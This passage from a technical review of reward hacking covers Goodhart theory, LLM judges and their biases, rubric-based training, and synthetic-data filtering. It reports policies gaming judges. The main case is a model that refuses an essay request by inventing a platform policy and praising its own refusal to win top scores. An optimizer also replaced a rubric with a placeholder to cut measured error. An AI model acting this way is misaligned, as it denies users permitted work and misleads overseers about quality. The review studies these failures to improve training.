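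They also simulated a recommender system whose designer underestimates how much past recommendations shape a user's tastes. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the designer's measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. The algorithm with the best measured score had a true score of 986, while the highest true score among the candidates was 56,539.

These theorems mostly assume that the error is independent of the goal, which is rarely true. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption. When the goal and the error follow bell curves, the result stays benign as long as the goal varies more than the error. The correlation between proxy and goal among the top-scoring answers shrinks toward zero, but the goal keeps rising. A developer who sees that correlation vanish therefore can't conclude that optimization has become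 harmful.

They also studied a heavy-tailed case in which the largest errors tend to fall on the worst answers. In that case, optimization drives the goal to its minimum, and faster when the tail is lighter. The result therefore depends on which answers get the large errors as well as on how heavy the tail is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had constructed an even worse case, in which the error has its heaviest tail for the worst outcomes and the goal falls without limit.

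Heavy tails also weaken the usual KL penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. This policy behaves like the starting policy almost all the time but very occasionally produces an output with an extremely high score. If the heavy tail comes from the proxy's error, the policy may be no more useful than the starting one. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, loosening the penalty can make expected quality arbitrarily high, provided that quality has no upper bound.

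The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested look light-tailed. One model's scores for 16,000 generated texts roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13. Doing so would have raised average reward by less than 0.03. This is reassuring for those two models, but the errors probably aren't independent of quality, and future sources of reward may have heavier tails.

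Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimization turns harmful, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a limit on optimization. Gao and colleagues' formula counts against the strongest form of this claim, since it correctly predicted the curve far beyond the data used to fit it. But they had a gold reward model to measure against. No one can fit such a curve for H itself, so Maier and colleagues' argument is stronger for a complete chain than for its last link.

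### Which proxies are safe to optimize

Some errors are harmless, such as a constant added to every score, an example Wahi also gives. The constant can even differ from question to question, because each answer is compared only with other answers to the same question. A reward model that gives low scores to all advice about money would still pick the right advice about the restaurant. The low scores would cause harm only if the developer also used them to decide which questions to keep in the training data.

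Best-of-n only requires the proxy to rank individual answers correctly. When a policy mixes answers, the proxy must also get the relative sizes of the differences between scores right. Suppose H scores a frank answer 1, a noncommittal one 0.6 and an encouraging one 0, while the proxy scores them 1, 0.3 and 0, in the same order. A policy that is always noncommittal scores higher under H than one that is frank half the time and encouraging half the time (0.6 against 0.5), but lower under the proxy (0.3 against 0.5). Training that moves from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy score and lowers the H score.

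*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. The paper proves that when every possible mixture of behavior is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of the rewards for what it does. Unless two such sums always rise and fall together, or one of them never changes, some change in the weights raises one and lowers the other.

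The result is less bleak when only a finite number of policies are possible. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set of policies, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither useless nor a copy of the true ranking. In their example, a robot can clean any combination of three equally valuable rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms.

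Their definition is conservative, as they acknowledge, because a proxy counts as hackable if a harmful change exists, even if training never finds it. Laidlaw and colleagues later proposed a narrower definition, under which reward hacking occurs only when the optimized policy does worse by the true reward than the base policy it started from. In the best-of-n example with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the proxy is hackable from the outset, overoptimization begins after 147 candidates, and reward hacking in the narrower sense begins only after 24 million.

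### Pressure without training

Wang and colleagues group many of these failures under what they call the proxy compression hypothesis. A score compresses a rich goal into a simple signal, so very different outputs, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can get the same score. Optimization amplifies whichever output earns that score most easily. When developers keep updating the evaluator and the policy in response to each other, the two may come to share blind spots. Wang and colleagues expect more capable models to move from exploiting surface features, such as length, to fabricating reasoning, manipulating the grader and finally tampering with the tests. The hypothesis is more useful for organizing known failures than for predicting when one will occur. Wahi points out that compression alone doesn't make hacking inevitable, since a single number can preserve the whole ordering a task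 needs.

The amplification does not require training. Wahi compares three ways of applying optimization pressure: changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs, and revising the prompt it receives with every task. He works through an example with five possible answers and two faulty proxies.

| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
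| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Without optimization, the average true reward is 0.31. Proxy A overrates the two rarest answers, d and e. Choosing the best of eight answers by that proxy raises the true reward to 0.68, because answer c usually wins. Choosing the best of 100 lowers it to 0.29, below the starting point, because the 100 answers often include d or e. In a mathematical stand-in for training, the true reward also rises and then falls, peaking at 0.67 and dropping to 0.40 at the strongest setting. The stand-in for prompting, which can shift the probabilities in only one way and by a limited amount, ends at 0.60.

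Proxy B overrates the answer that is already the most common, and optimizing for it doesn't improve the true reward even at first. Choosing whichever of two answers proxy B scores higher lowers the true reward from 0.31 to 0.18. Prompting, which looked the safest under proxy A, lowers it to 0.04. None of the three methods is always the safest, because the damage depends on which answers a method can easily reach and whether the proxy overrates them.

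The rise-and-fall curve also may not appear in every case. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the pattern is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-n. As Wahi notes, the paper's analysis also allows for steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement.

Wahi also reports a case from a working system in which an automated process revised a prompt to get better verdicts from a judge. One revision raised the share of explanations that the judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. The model's weights did not change. A developer can read and undo a change to a prompt much more easily than a change to weights, but until someone notices, the new wording affects every task the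 system handles.

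## Models as graders

Developers can build a judge into a proxy chain in several ways, which leave people with different amounts to do.

### Where people enter the chain

The counts here include every written text that guides the grading, so InstructGPT's chain has three links rather than two.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, used a model instead of contractors to judge which answers were harmful. In the first stage, a model answers a prompt, criticizes its answer using a written principle, and revises it. The researchers then train the model to imitate the revised answers. In the second stage, a model reads two answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and a reward model learns from these choices. This chain also has three links: from H to the principles, from the principles to the model's choices, and from those choices to the reward model's scores. AI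 feedback replaced a link here without adding one. People wrote the principles and still compared answers for helpfulness, but no longer for harmlessness.

A developer can also leave out the reward model and train directly on a judge's grades. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method. The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion in a rubric, and the reward is the share of the available points that the answer earns. Suppose the rubric for the restaurant question gives 5 points for saying that the user could lose everything, 3 for asking how much they can afford to lose, and 2 for a friendly tone. An answer that meets the first and last criteria gets a reward of 0.7. If people write the rubric, this chain has only two links.

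Good rubrics take a lot of work because each question needs its own. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, count more than 48,000 criteria in HealthBench, a medical benchmark of 5,000 conversations. Training often uses several times as many prompts as HealthBench has conversations, so developers may have a model write the rubrics. This adds a link to the proxy chain, because people then write only general instructions for that model and may never see the rubric for a particular question. Distillation adds another link when a developer trains a small judge to reproduce the verdicts of a large one, which is expensive to run.

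| Design | Proxies after H | Links | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | Guidelines, people's choices, reward model's scores | 3 | Write guidelines and compare answers |
| AI feedback | Principles, a model's choices, reward model's scores | 3 | Write principles |
| Judge with a human-written rubric | Rubric, judge's verdicts | 2 | Write criteria for each question |
| Judge with a model-written rubric | Instructions, rubric, judge's verdicts | 3 | Write general instructions |
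| Small judge distilled from a large one, with a model-written rubric | Instructions, rubric, large judge's verdicts, small judge's verdicts | 4 | Write general instructions |

People can also check a judge against their own ratings, but this doesn't always happen. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 studies. Thirteen used no human experts to validate the judge, and 21 used one to four. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, describes a judge that its developers used for training. They had compared it with another model's labels, but not with the preferences of people who speak those languages.

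### The case for judges

The plainest argument for using models as judges is that they cost less than people. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes training runs in which a judge graded at least 1,024 answers at each of up to 1,200 steps, or more than 1.2 million answers in a full run. Human ratings would have cost over a million dollars at a dollar each, the low end of Lambert's estimate for a human comparison. However, Liu and colleagues needed as many servers to run judges that reason before scoring as they did to train the policy.

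Judges can also grade work that fixed rules grade badly. *SeekJudge* (2026) trained agents to operate a computer, using either a judge's grades or the benchmark's own rule-based checks as the reward. The judge-trained agents' success rate on the test tasks was 3.3 percentage points higher, a difference of about 2.9 standard errors.

Another advantage is consistency. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared how three examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. All 29 graders largely agreed where the grading rules were explicit. When the rules left a point open, the examiners split between two defensible readings, and the models overwhelmingly adopted the one most examiners chose. A developer who wants a single standard may welcome this, but the minority reading then disappears from the training signal.

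Model judges often agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests models for undesirable behavior, a judge matched human annotators 86.7% of the time, and the annotators matched each other 88.9% of the time. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared judges with five experts on three scores, and judge-expert agreement on each score fell within the range of agreement among the experts. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a judge comparing AI-written research reports agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time, but this test used just ten pairs of reports.

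How often a model judge agrees with experts depends on what it has to match. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median agreement with experts of 83% across 13 studies. In one of the studies it reviewed, a judge matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

Averaging the experts' ratings can also make a judge look better than it is, as *What Users Cannot See* (2026) points out. On the hardest of the paper's three measures of emotional support, two experts agreed with each other at 0.40 (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), while two judges agreed with the experts' average at about 0.64. But averaging removes some of each expert's noise, so a third, equally good expert would also have agreed more closely with the average, at about 0.48 if we treat these figures as correlations and the experts' errors as independent. The judges still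 have some advantage, but the experts' 0.40 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.64.

Like the accuracy figures for InstructGPT's reward model, these comparisons mostly come from ordinary outputs, which no one has optimized against the judge.

### Biases

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as a sum:

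judge's score = true reward + bias + noise

Bias, unlike noise, favors certain kinds of answer, so training can increase it. The paper defines reward hacking as a rise in average bias during training.

Model graders are often too lenient toward work that looks professional. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that never released the memory it used and would eventually crash. A model judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional style, while a human expert gave it 1. Another judge gave 4 out of 5 to code that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error, and it described the error handling as defensive. This judge had identified the relevant code but misjudged it, so telling it to read more carefully might not have helped.

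Judges also tend to prefer text written by models. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed a section from well-regarded computer science papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write replacements of similar length. The same two models, acting as judges, chose the replacement over the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and the judge. When a model wrote a rubric for each section, the replacement won every time. These rubrics listed the paper's claims and results, so they rewarded sections that tried to summarize the whole paper. Li and colleagues assume that the originals were better, which is plausible for carefully chosen papers but may not hold for every section.

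Self-preference is the tendency of a judge to overrate its own outputs. Pombal and colleagues measure it using outputs that fail a criterion. They divide the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own outputs by the rate at which it wrongly passes those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Most judges had a ratio above 1, even with objective criteria such as whether code passes a test. On a coding benchmark, GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it had a ratio of 20. Its mistakes were mostly on its own code, possibly because a model that misunderstands a problem when writing code misunderstands it in the same way when checking the code.

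Self-preference varies from judge to judge. On HealthBench, GPT-5 overrated its own answers 1.54 times as often as those of unrelated models, but several other judges overrated their own answers less often than those of unrelated models. On an instruction-following test, a panel of judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

Hiding who wrote an answer does little to stop a model judge from favoring its own. In the medical comparisons of *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and telling the judges which model wrote each answer made the effect slightly smaller. Answers from the judge's own model family received about the same advantage. Developers often use a judge from the same family as the policy they are training, and such a judge may be most lenient toward the mistakes that the policy is most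 likely to make.

### Training against a rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how these errors change during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (gpt-oss-120b) to apply the rubrics. A panel of three leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic served as a reference. On the original model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

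Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving.

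The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion (36% of cases), when it only implied the required content (35%), and when it said something related but different (29%). For example, if a criterion requires an answer to warn that the user could lose everything and to ask what they can afford, a judge might credit an answer that only gives the warning.

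A stronger judge makes scores follow the rubric more closely, but it can't make up for what the rubric omits. Even after training with the strong judge, judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. Most criteria checked whether an answer contained something, so the trained model wrote answers that were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

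### When the gold judge is wrong

Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale adapted Gao and colleagues' overoptimization experiment by using a language model as the gold judge. The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, and they used its scores, from 0 to 9, to build about 164,000 training examples. They then trained smaller judges on these scores, starting from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate scores.

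On a fixed test set, reasoning and non-reasoning judges showed similar agreement with the gold judge. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the largest non-reasoning judge scored 87.8, and a reasoning judge less than a third of its size scored 85.9.

The researchers then trained three small language models against these judges. With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually got the highest possible score from the judge they trained on, while their gold scores followed the familiar curve, rising and then falling sharply. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but neither size nor a KL penalty prevented it.

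With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. This looked like success by the standard of earlier experiments until the researchers read the outputs.

In one example, the user asked for at least 350 words on habits a person should change to become successful. A model built on Llama-3.1-8B refused, claiming that platform policy forbade it to write essays. It then added a line suggesting that the answer had ended, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The gold judge accepted the invented policy and gave the answer a 9. The researchers inspected more than 100 of the model's outputs, and all of them used the same strategy. The gold judge's prompt already contained rules against such tricks, and rewriting it several times didn't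 help.

The strategy also worked on a judge that had played no part in training. In the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative-writing questions, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on the hard prompts, but another version trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers scored 86.2% on those and 90.8% on creative writing. Policies built on the two other base models did worse on the benchmark.

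The gold judge's reasoning seems to have been essential. Reasoning judges that learned without it agreed with the gold judge nearly as well, but policies trained on them showed ordinary reward hacking, with falling gold scores. Rubrics written by the gold judge raised the largest non-reasoning judge's agreement to 89.7, slightly above the best reasoning judge's 89.3, but the policy trained on it still hacked it.

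The result exposes a limit of all gold-judge experiments. The training judge's score has three parts:

training judge's score = H + gold judge's error + copying error

The experiment uses the first two parts together as the truth, so it can detect exploitation only of the third, the copying error. If the gold score falls, the policy has exploited copying errors, but if it rises, the answers may be improving or the policy may be exploiting errors the two judges share. As the training judge becomes a better copy of the gold judge, the copying error shrinks and the measured overoptimization falls, however large the gold judge's own errors are.

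Gao and colleagues' curves still describe the link they tested, but a gold score that keeps rising is weak evidence that a whole chain is sound. A second judge helps only if its errors differ from the first judge's. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b are both OpenAI models from 2025. The experiment doesn't show whether another developer's model would have accepted the same trick, and newer judges may do better. People discovered the problem here by reading the outputs.

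### Trying to repair a judge

A revised prompt for a contract-review system raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, with no gain in precision. The judge compared the system's explanations with those of human reviewers, and the new prompt made every explanation begin with boilerplate full of the judge's favored terms. Wahi's compliance test sets had fewer than 20 cases each, so the exact percentages mean little, but the jump is too large for one or two cases to explain.

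An obvious response is to improve the judge's instructions. Wahi tried this with a judge that rated code quality in 54 software directories from 1 to 5, and compared its scores with reference scores after each of six rounds.

| Round | Instructions to the judge | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
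| 3 | Score limits for code with memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for another kind of leak | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons first, score last | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that rewriting a rubric achieves little and that changing the order of the judge's output works better. The evidence is suggestive at most, because the first five rounds differ by no more than two directories and the last round beat the original by three. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the directories. The other 39 reference scores came from a model that Wahi had tuned to match the engineers, so the table mostly measures agreement between two models. On a 15-directory subset used for tuning, the final instructions produced an 80% match.

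The advice to put reasons first may not hold for other judges. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that explained themselves before the verdict, after it, or not at all. Policies trained on judges that explained themselves after the verdict did best in 12 of 16 settings, mostly with a small judge. When a weak judge explains first, a faulty explanation may lead it to the wrong verdict.

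Automating these repairs creates a new proxy, the judge's agreement with the reference scores, and an optimizer can exploit that too. In an early version of Wahi's system, the optimizer replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The software could no longer read the judge's output, so it recorded a score of 3 for everything. Because 3 was close to the average human score, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the placeholder. A person found the mistake in an audit.

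### Accuracy and usefulness

A judge can perform well on a fixed test set and still be of little help in choosing between answers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated 0.47 with the reference scores. In the Gaussian model used earlier, selecting the answer the judge scored highest would achieve 47% of the gain from perfect selection, but in practice it achieved 21%. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice.

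The main reason is that most of the variation in scores was between prompts. A judge that gives high scores to all answers to easy questions and low scores to all answers to hard ones can agree well with the reference scores without helping anyone choose between answers to the same question. Landesberg's figures imply that about 0.41 of the 0.47 came from differences between prompts and only 0.06 from differences between answers to the same prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27. The judge also gave both answers the same score in two-thirds of the pairs it had to choose between.

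Adding deliberately bad answers to the test raised the overall correlation to 0.82 without making the judge any better at telling similar answers apart. Asking the judge to compare two answers helped a lot when there were only two candidates, but not in a stricter test with four. A newer judge, GPT-5.2, did much better in a smaller test, with a correlation of 0.70 within prompts and 69% of the possible gain.

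Training also depends on differences between answers. Zhang and colleagues used an algorithm that samples eight answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight get the same reward, the policy learns nothing from them. Suppose every answer to the restaurant question mentions the risk. A judge that can only reply true or false gives them all the same credit, while one that rates from 0 to 10 can score a clear warning above a passing remark.

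With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, ratings from 0 to 10 were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings tested, but training on the ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. With a smaller judge, the ratings produced the better policy in only three of eight. The gains with gpt-oss-20b were modest, between 0.005 and 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. The final grader was gpt-oss-120b, which is from the same family as gpt-oss-20b, so the two may share some errors.

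A test set also can't show which of a judge's flaws a policy will exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) explains that training reinforces a pattern only if the judge rewards it and the policy produces it. Two policies trained on the same judge may therefore exploit different flaws. A judge can also accept more answers when the policy has improved little or not at all. In one experiment in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), the share of test answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, with no detectable gain in the policy's accuracy.

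A judge's accuracy still matters in training. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the judge that agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria produced much less hacking than the one that agreed on 76% to 83%. Accuracy can also predict how well a judge ranks whole systems. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested 30 judges on agents that operate phones and found a correlation of 0.90 between a standard measure of a judge's accuracy and how well it ranked the agents. Ranking averages each judge's verdicts over many tasks, so random errors partly cancel. The agents also had not trained against the judges.

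Flawed judges can also improve selection substantially. When Zhang and colleagues used judges to pick the best of several answers, the chosen answers beat a single unselected answer in all 32 settings. The average gain rose from 7.8 points with four candidates to 17.2 with 40, again with gpt-oss-120b as the final grader.

### Giving rubrics an outside anchor

When a model writes the rubrics, a developer can still base them on evidence from outside the model. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model revised a rubric until a judge's verdicts matched the real outcomes of tasks, such as whether a customer-service agent had actually changed a booking. On new customer-service tasks, the judge passed 11.5% of failed attempts with the revised rubric and 17.3% with a generic one, a difference of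 only three cases. Its overall agreement with the real outcomes did not improve significantly.

Li and colleagues anchor their rubrics to expert writing. A model writes a missing section of a published paper, and an optimizer revises the instructions for writing rubrics until the rubrics score the human original above the model's version. The researchers then train the model on those rubrics, look for new rubrics that distinguish the trained model's writing from the experts', and repeat. The human input to this chain is papers that people have already written, so nobody has to rate anything new.

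The researchers built three sets of rubrics this way. They trained on the first two and kept the third for testing. In the table, the human original always scores 10.

| Model | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After training on the first set | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After training on the first two sets | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

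Training on the first set of rubrics raised the model's score on that set above the human experts' score but lowered its score on the second set from 10.4 to 7.0. Part of this drop was expected, because the researchers built the second set to find faults in the newly trained model. But the untrained model scored higher on the same rubrics, which suggests that training introduced those faults. The score on the third set did not change, so none of the first round's apparent progress carried over to it.

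The second round of training restored the lost score and raised the score on the third set. In a small blind test, the researchers read sections written for their own papers and preferred the final model's version to the untrained model's in 16 of 18 comparisons.

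## Synthetic data and the filters that select it

Synthetic data is training data that a model or another automated process produces. A judge or verifier can also decide which model-written answers go into the training data. In the usual cycle, a model produces outputs, a filter accepts some of them, and the developer trains the next model to imitate the accepted ones, then repeats the process with that model.

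The filter works as a reward, even though nothing in this cycle computes one. Suppose half of a model's answers to the restaurant question are encouraging and half are frank, and a slightly erratic judge accepts 90% of the encouraging answers and 60% of the frank ones. Then 60% of the accepted answers are encouraging, and a model that imitates them perfectly gives encouraging answers 60% of the time. Each further round multiplies the odds of an encouraging answer by 1.5. After five rounds 88% of the answers are encouraging, and after ten rounds 98% are, although the judge accepts most frank answers in every round.

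Training on synthetic data can have three distinct effects. When a model trains on its own unfiltered output, errors accumulate and rare kinds of output disappear, a process called model collapse. When a filter selects the output, the model drifts toward what the filter selects for. A trait of the generating model can also pass to the model trained on its data, even if the filter has removed every visible sign of it.

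### Collapse without a filter

Sampling alone can cause model collapse. Suppose one in 100 of a model's answers about restaurants warns against personally guaranteeing the lease. If the developer trains the next model on 100 of these answers, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the warning. If none does, later rounds can't bring it back. Sampling also makes averages drift, because each model that estimates an average from n samples of its predecessor's output adds a new error with variance σ²/n, and nothing in later rounds corrects it.

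*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct became worse at predicting a standard test text after each of five rounds of training on its own highly random output. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, note that this kind of model collapse is strongest when synthetic data gradually replaces real data, but that mixing real data into every round can reduce it.

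### Drift toward the filter's center

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study what a filter changes, using linear regression. Each data point follows y = xᵀθ* + noise, where θ* is the list of true coefficients. The developer first estimates θ* from a small real sample. The verifier has partial knowledge, in the form of a ball with center θ_c and radius r that contains θ*. It accepts a synthetic point if

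|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

where σ_c is an allowance for noise. The verifier gives only a yes or a no, and its bias is the distance between θ_c and θ*.

For example, suppose the assistant has to say how many months of living costs a user should keep in reserve before investing in a friend's business, and the right answer under H is 6. A model trained on a few human answers gives recommendations that follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 months and a standard deviation of 1 month. A judge accepts anything from 4.5 to 8.5 months. In each round, the developer generates a very large number of answers, moves the model's mean to the mean of the accepted ones, and keeps the standard deviation at 1 month.

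| Round | Average recommendation (months) | Error | Share the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.00 | 1.00 | 69% |
| 1 | 5.51 | 0.49 | 84% |
| 2 | 5.79 | 0.21 | 90% |
| 3 | 5.97 | 0.03 | 92% |
| 4 | 6.10 | 0.10 | 94% |
| 6 | 6.27 | 0.27 | 95% |
| 10 | 6.42 | 0.42 | 95% |
| Limit | 6.50 | 0.50 | 95% |

At the start the judge rejects many low answers and almost no high ones, so the average rises. It stops rising only when the judge rejects as many high answers as low ones, which happens at 6.5, the middle of the accepted range, even though the judge accepts 6 and 6.5 alike. The acceptance rate keeps climbing while the error falls and then grows, so a developer who watched only that rate would have no reason to stop at round three.

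Yi and colleagues prove more generally that if the number of accepted samples grows without limit from round to round, the estimate converges to θ_c, which they call the verifier's knowledge center. A stricter verifier with the same center makes the estimate converge faster, but to the same value. A filter with only one bound has no center. For example, if the judge required at least 4.5 months and set no maximum, the recommendation would keep rising, but more and more slowly.

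The early gain comes from trading variance for bias. In the one-dimensional case with n₀ real and n₁ accepted synthetic samples, the expected squared error after one round, in units of σ², is approximately

m₂/n₁ + m₁² + (m₂² + m₁m₃)/n₀

compared with 1/n₀ before it. Here m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the mean, the variance and the third central moment of a standard bell curve centered on the truth and cut off at the edges of the accepted range. If the filter is centered on the truth and accepts everything within two standard deviations, m₁ and m₃ are zero and m₂ is 0.77. With unlimited synthetic data, one round then cuts the squared error by 40%, as much as collecting two-thirds more real data would. If the filter is off-center, m₁² remains however much data of either kind the developer has.

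In the example the error fell and then rose because the starting estimate and the filter's center lay on opposite sides of the truth. Averaged over all the starting samples a developer might have drawn, the same shape appears for any biased filter, at least if each round shrinks the distance to the center by a constant factor. Let v be the average squared error of the starting estimate, c the filter's bias, and s the share of the original distance that is left. With unlimited synthetic data,

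average squared error = s²v + (1 − s)²c²

As s goes from 1 to 0, the squared error starts at v, falls to c²v/(c² + v), and ends at c². If the bias c is half a month, the squared error with four real answers falls from 0.25 to 0.125 and then returns to 0.25. With 100 real answers, it falls only from 0.01 to 0.0096 and then rises to 0.25. A biased filter is therefore most useful when real data are scarce, and does mostly harm when they are plentiful.

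The pull toward the center also depends on the kind of model. The retrained model in the example is always a full bell curve, so some of its answers always fall outside the accepted range. A model flexible enough to copy the accepted answers exactly would stop changing after one round, because all its answers would pass. Language models are far more flexible than a bell curve, so the theorem is better evidence for the direction of the drift than for where it ends.

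### Tests on digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues tested the cycle on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on only 500 real images. In each of 40 rounds, a second model scored the generated digits for realism, and they retrained the generator on the top 10% for each digit. They measured quality by Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). The best filtered generator reached 21.17, close to the 17.56 of one trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, quality became much worse.

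However, the strongest verifier was trained on all 60,000 images. The generator was trained directly on only 500 of them, but through the verifier's verdicts it also gained some of what the verifier had learned from the rest. Verifiers trained on fewer real images gave smaller gains, and the weak ones led to an early plateau or a decline, as the theory predicts.

The other test used XSUM, a set of news articles with human-written summaries. A language model with 135 million parameters, first trained on an eighth of the data, wrote summaries of the training articles. The filter kept the eighth of them that shared the most words with the human summaries. Over 15 rounds of retraining, the model's score on test articles rose and then leveled off. Without the filter, the score fluctuated around its starting value and did not collapse. This shows that filtered retraining can work on text, but the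 filter relied on human summaries. Filtering without them would be a harder and more realistic test.

### Drift toward the curator's favorites

People often filter synthetic data by picking the outputs they prefer. An image generator such as Midjourney shows a user four pictures, the user picks one to enlarge, and the picked images later appear in training datasets. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) model the user as picking one of K outputs, each with probability proportional to e^{r(x)}, where r(x) is how much the user likes output x. With K = 2, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

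When K is large, one round of retraining multiplies the probability of each output by a factor proportional to e^r(x), so after t rounds the total factor is proportional to e^(t·r(x)). Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of β = 1/t gives exactly the same policy. In the earlier example, where raters chose the encouraging answer nine times in ten, the model gives that answer 90% of the time after one round, as it would with β = 1, and 99% of the time after two rounds, as it would with β = ½. Each extra round therefore has the same effect as weakening the penalty, even though no one has set one.

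Ferbach and colleagues prove that, for any K above 1, each round raises the average of e^r by at least

((K − 1)/K) × (variance of e^r) / (its highest value)

The average stops rising only when the variance is zero, meaning every output is one the curator likes as much as possible. In theory, variety that makes no difference to the curator survives, because outputs tied for the top keep their relative frequencies.

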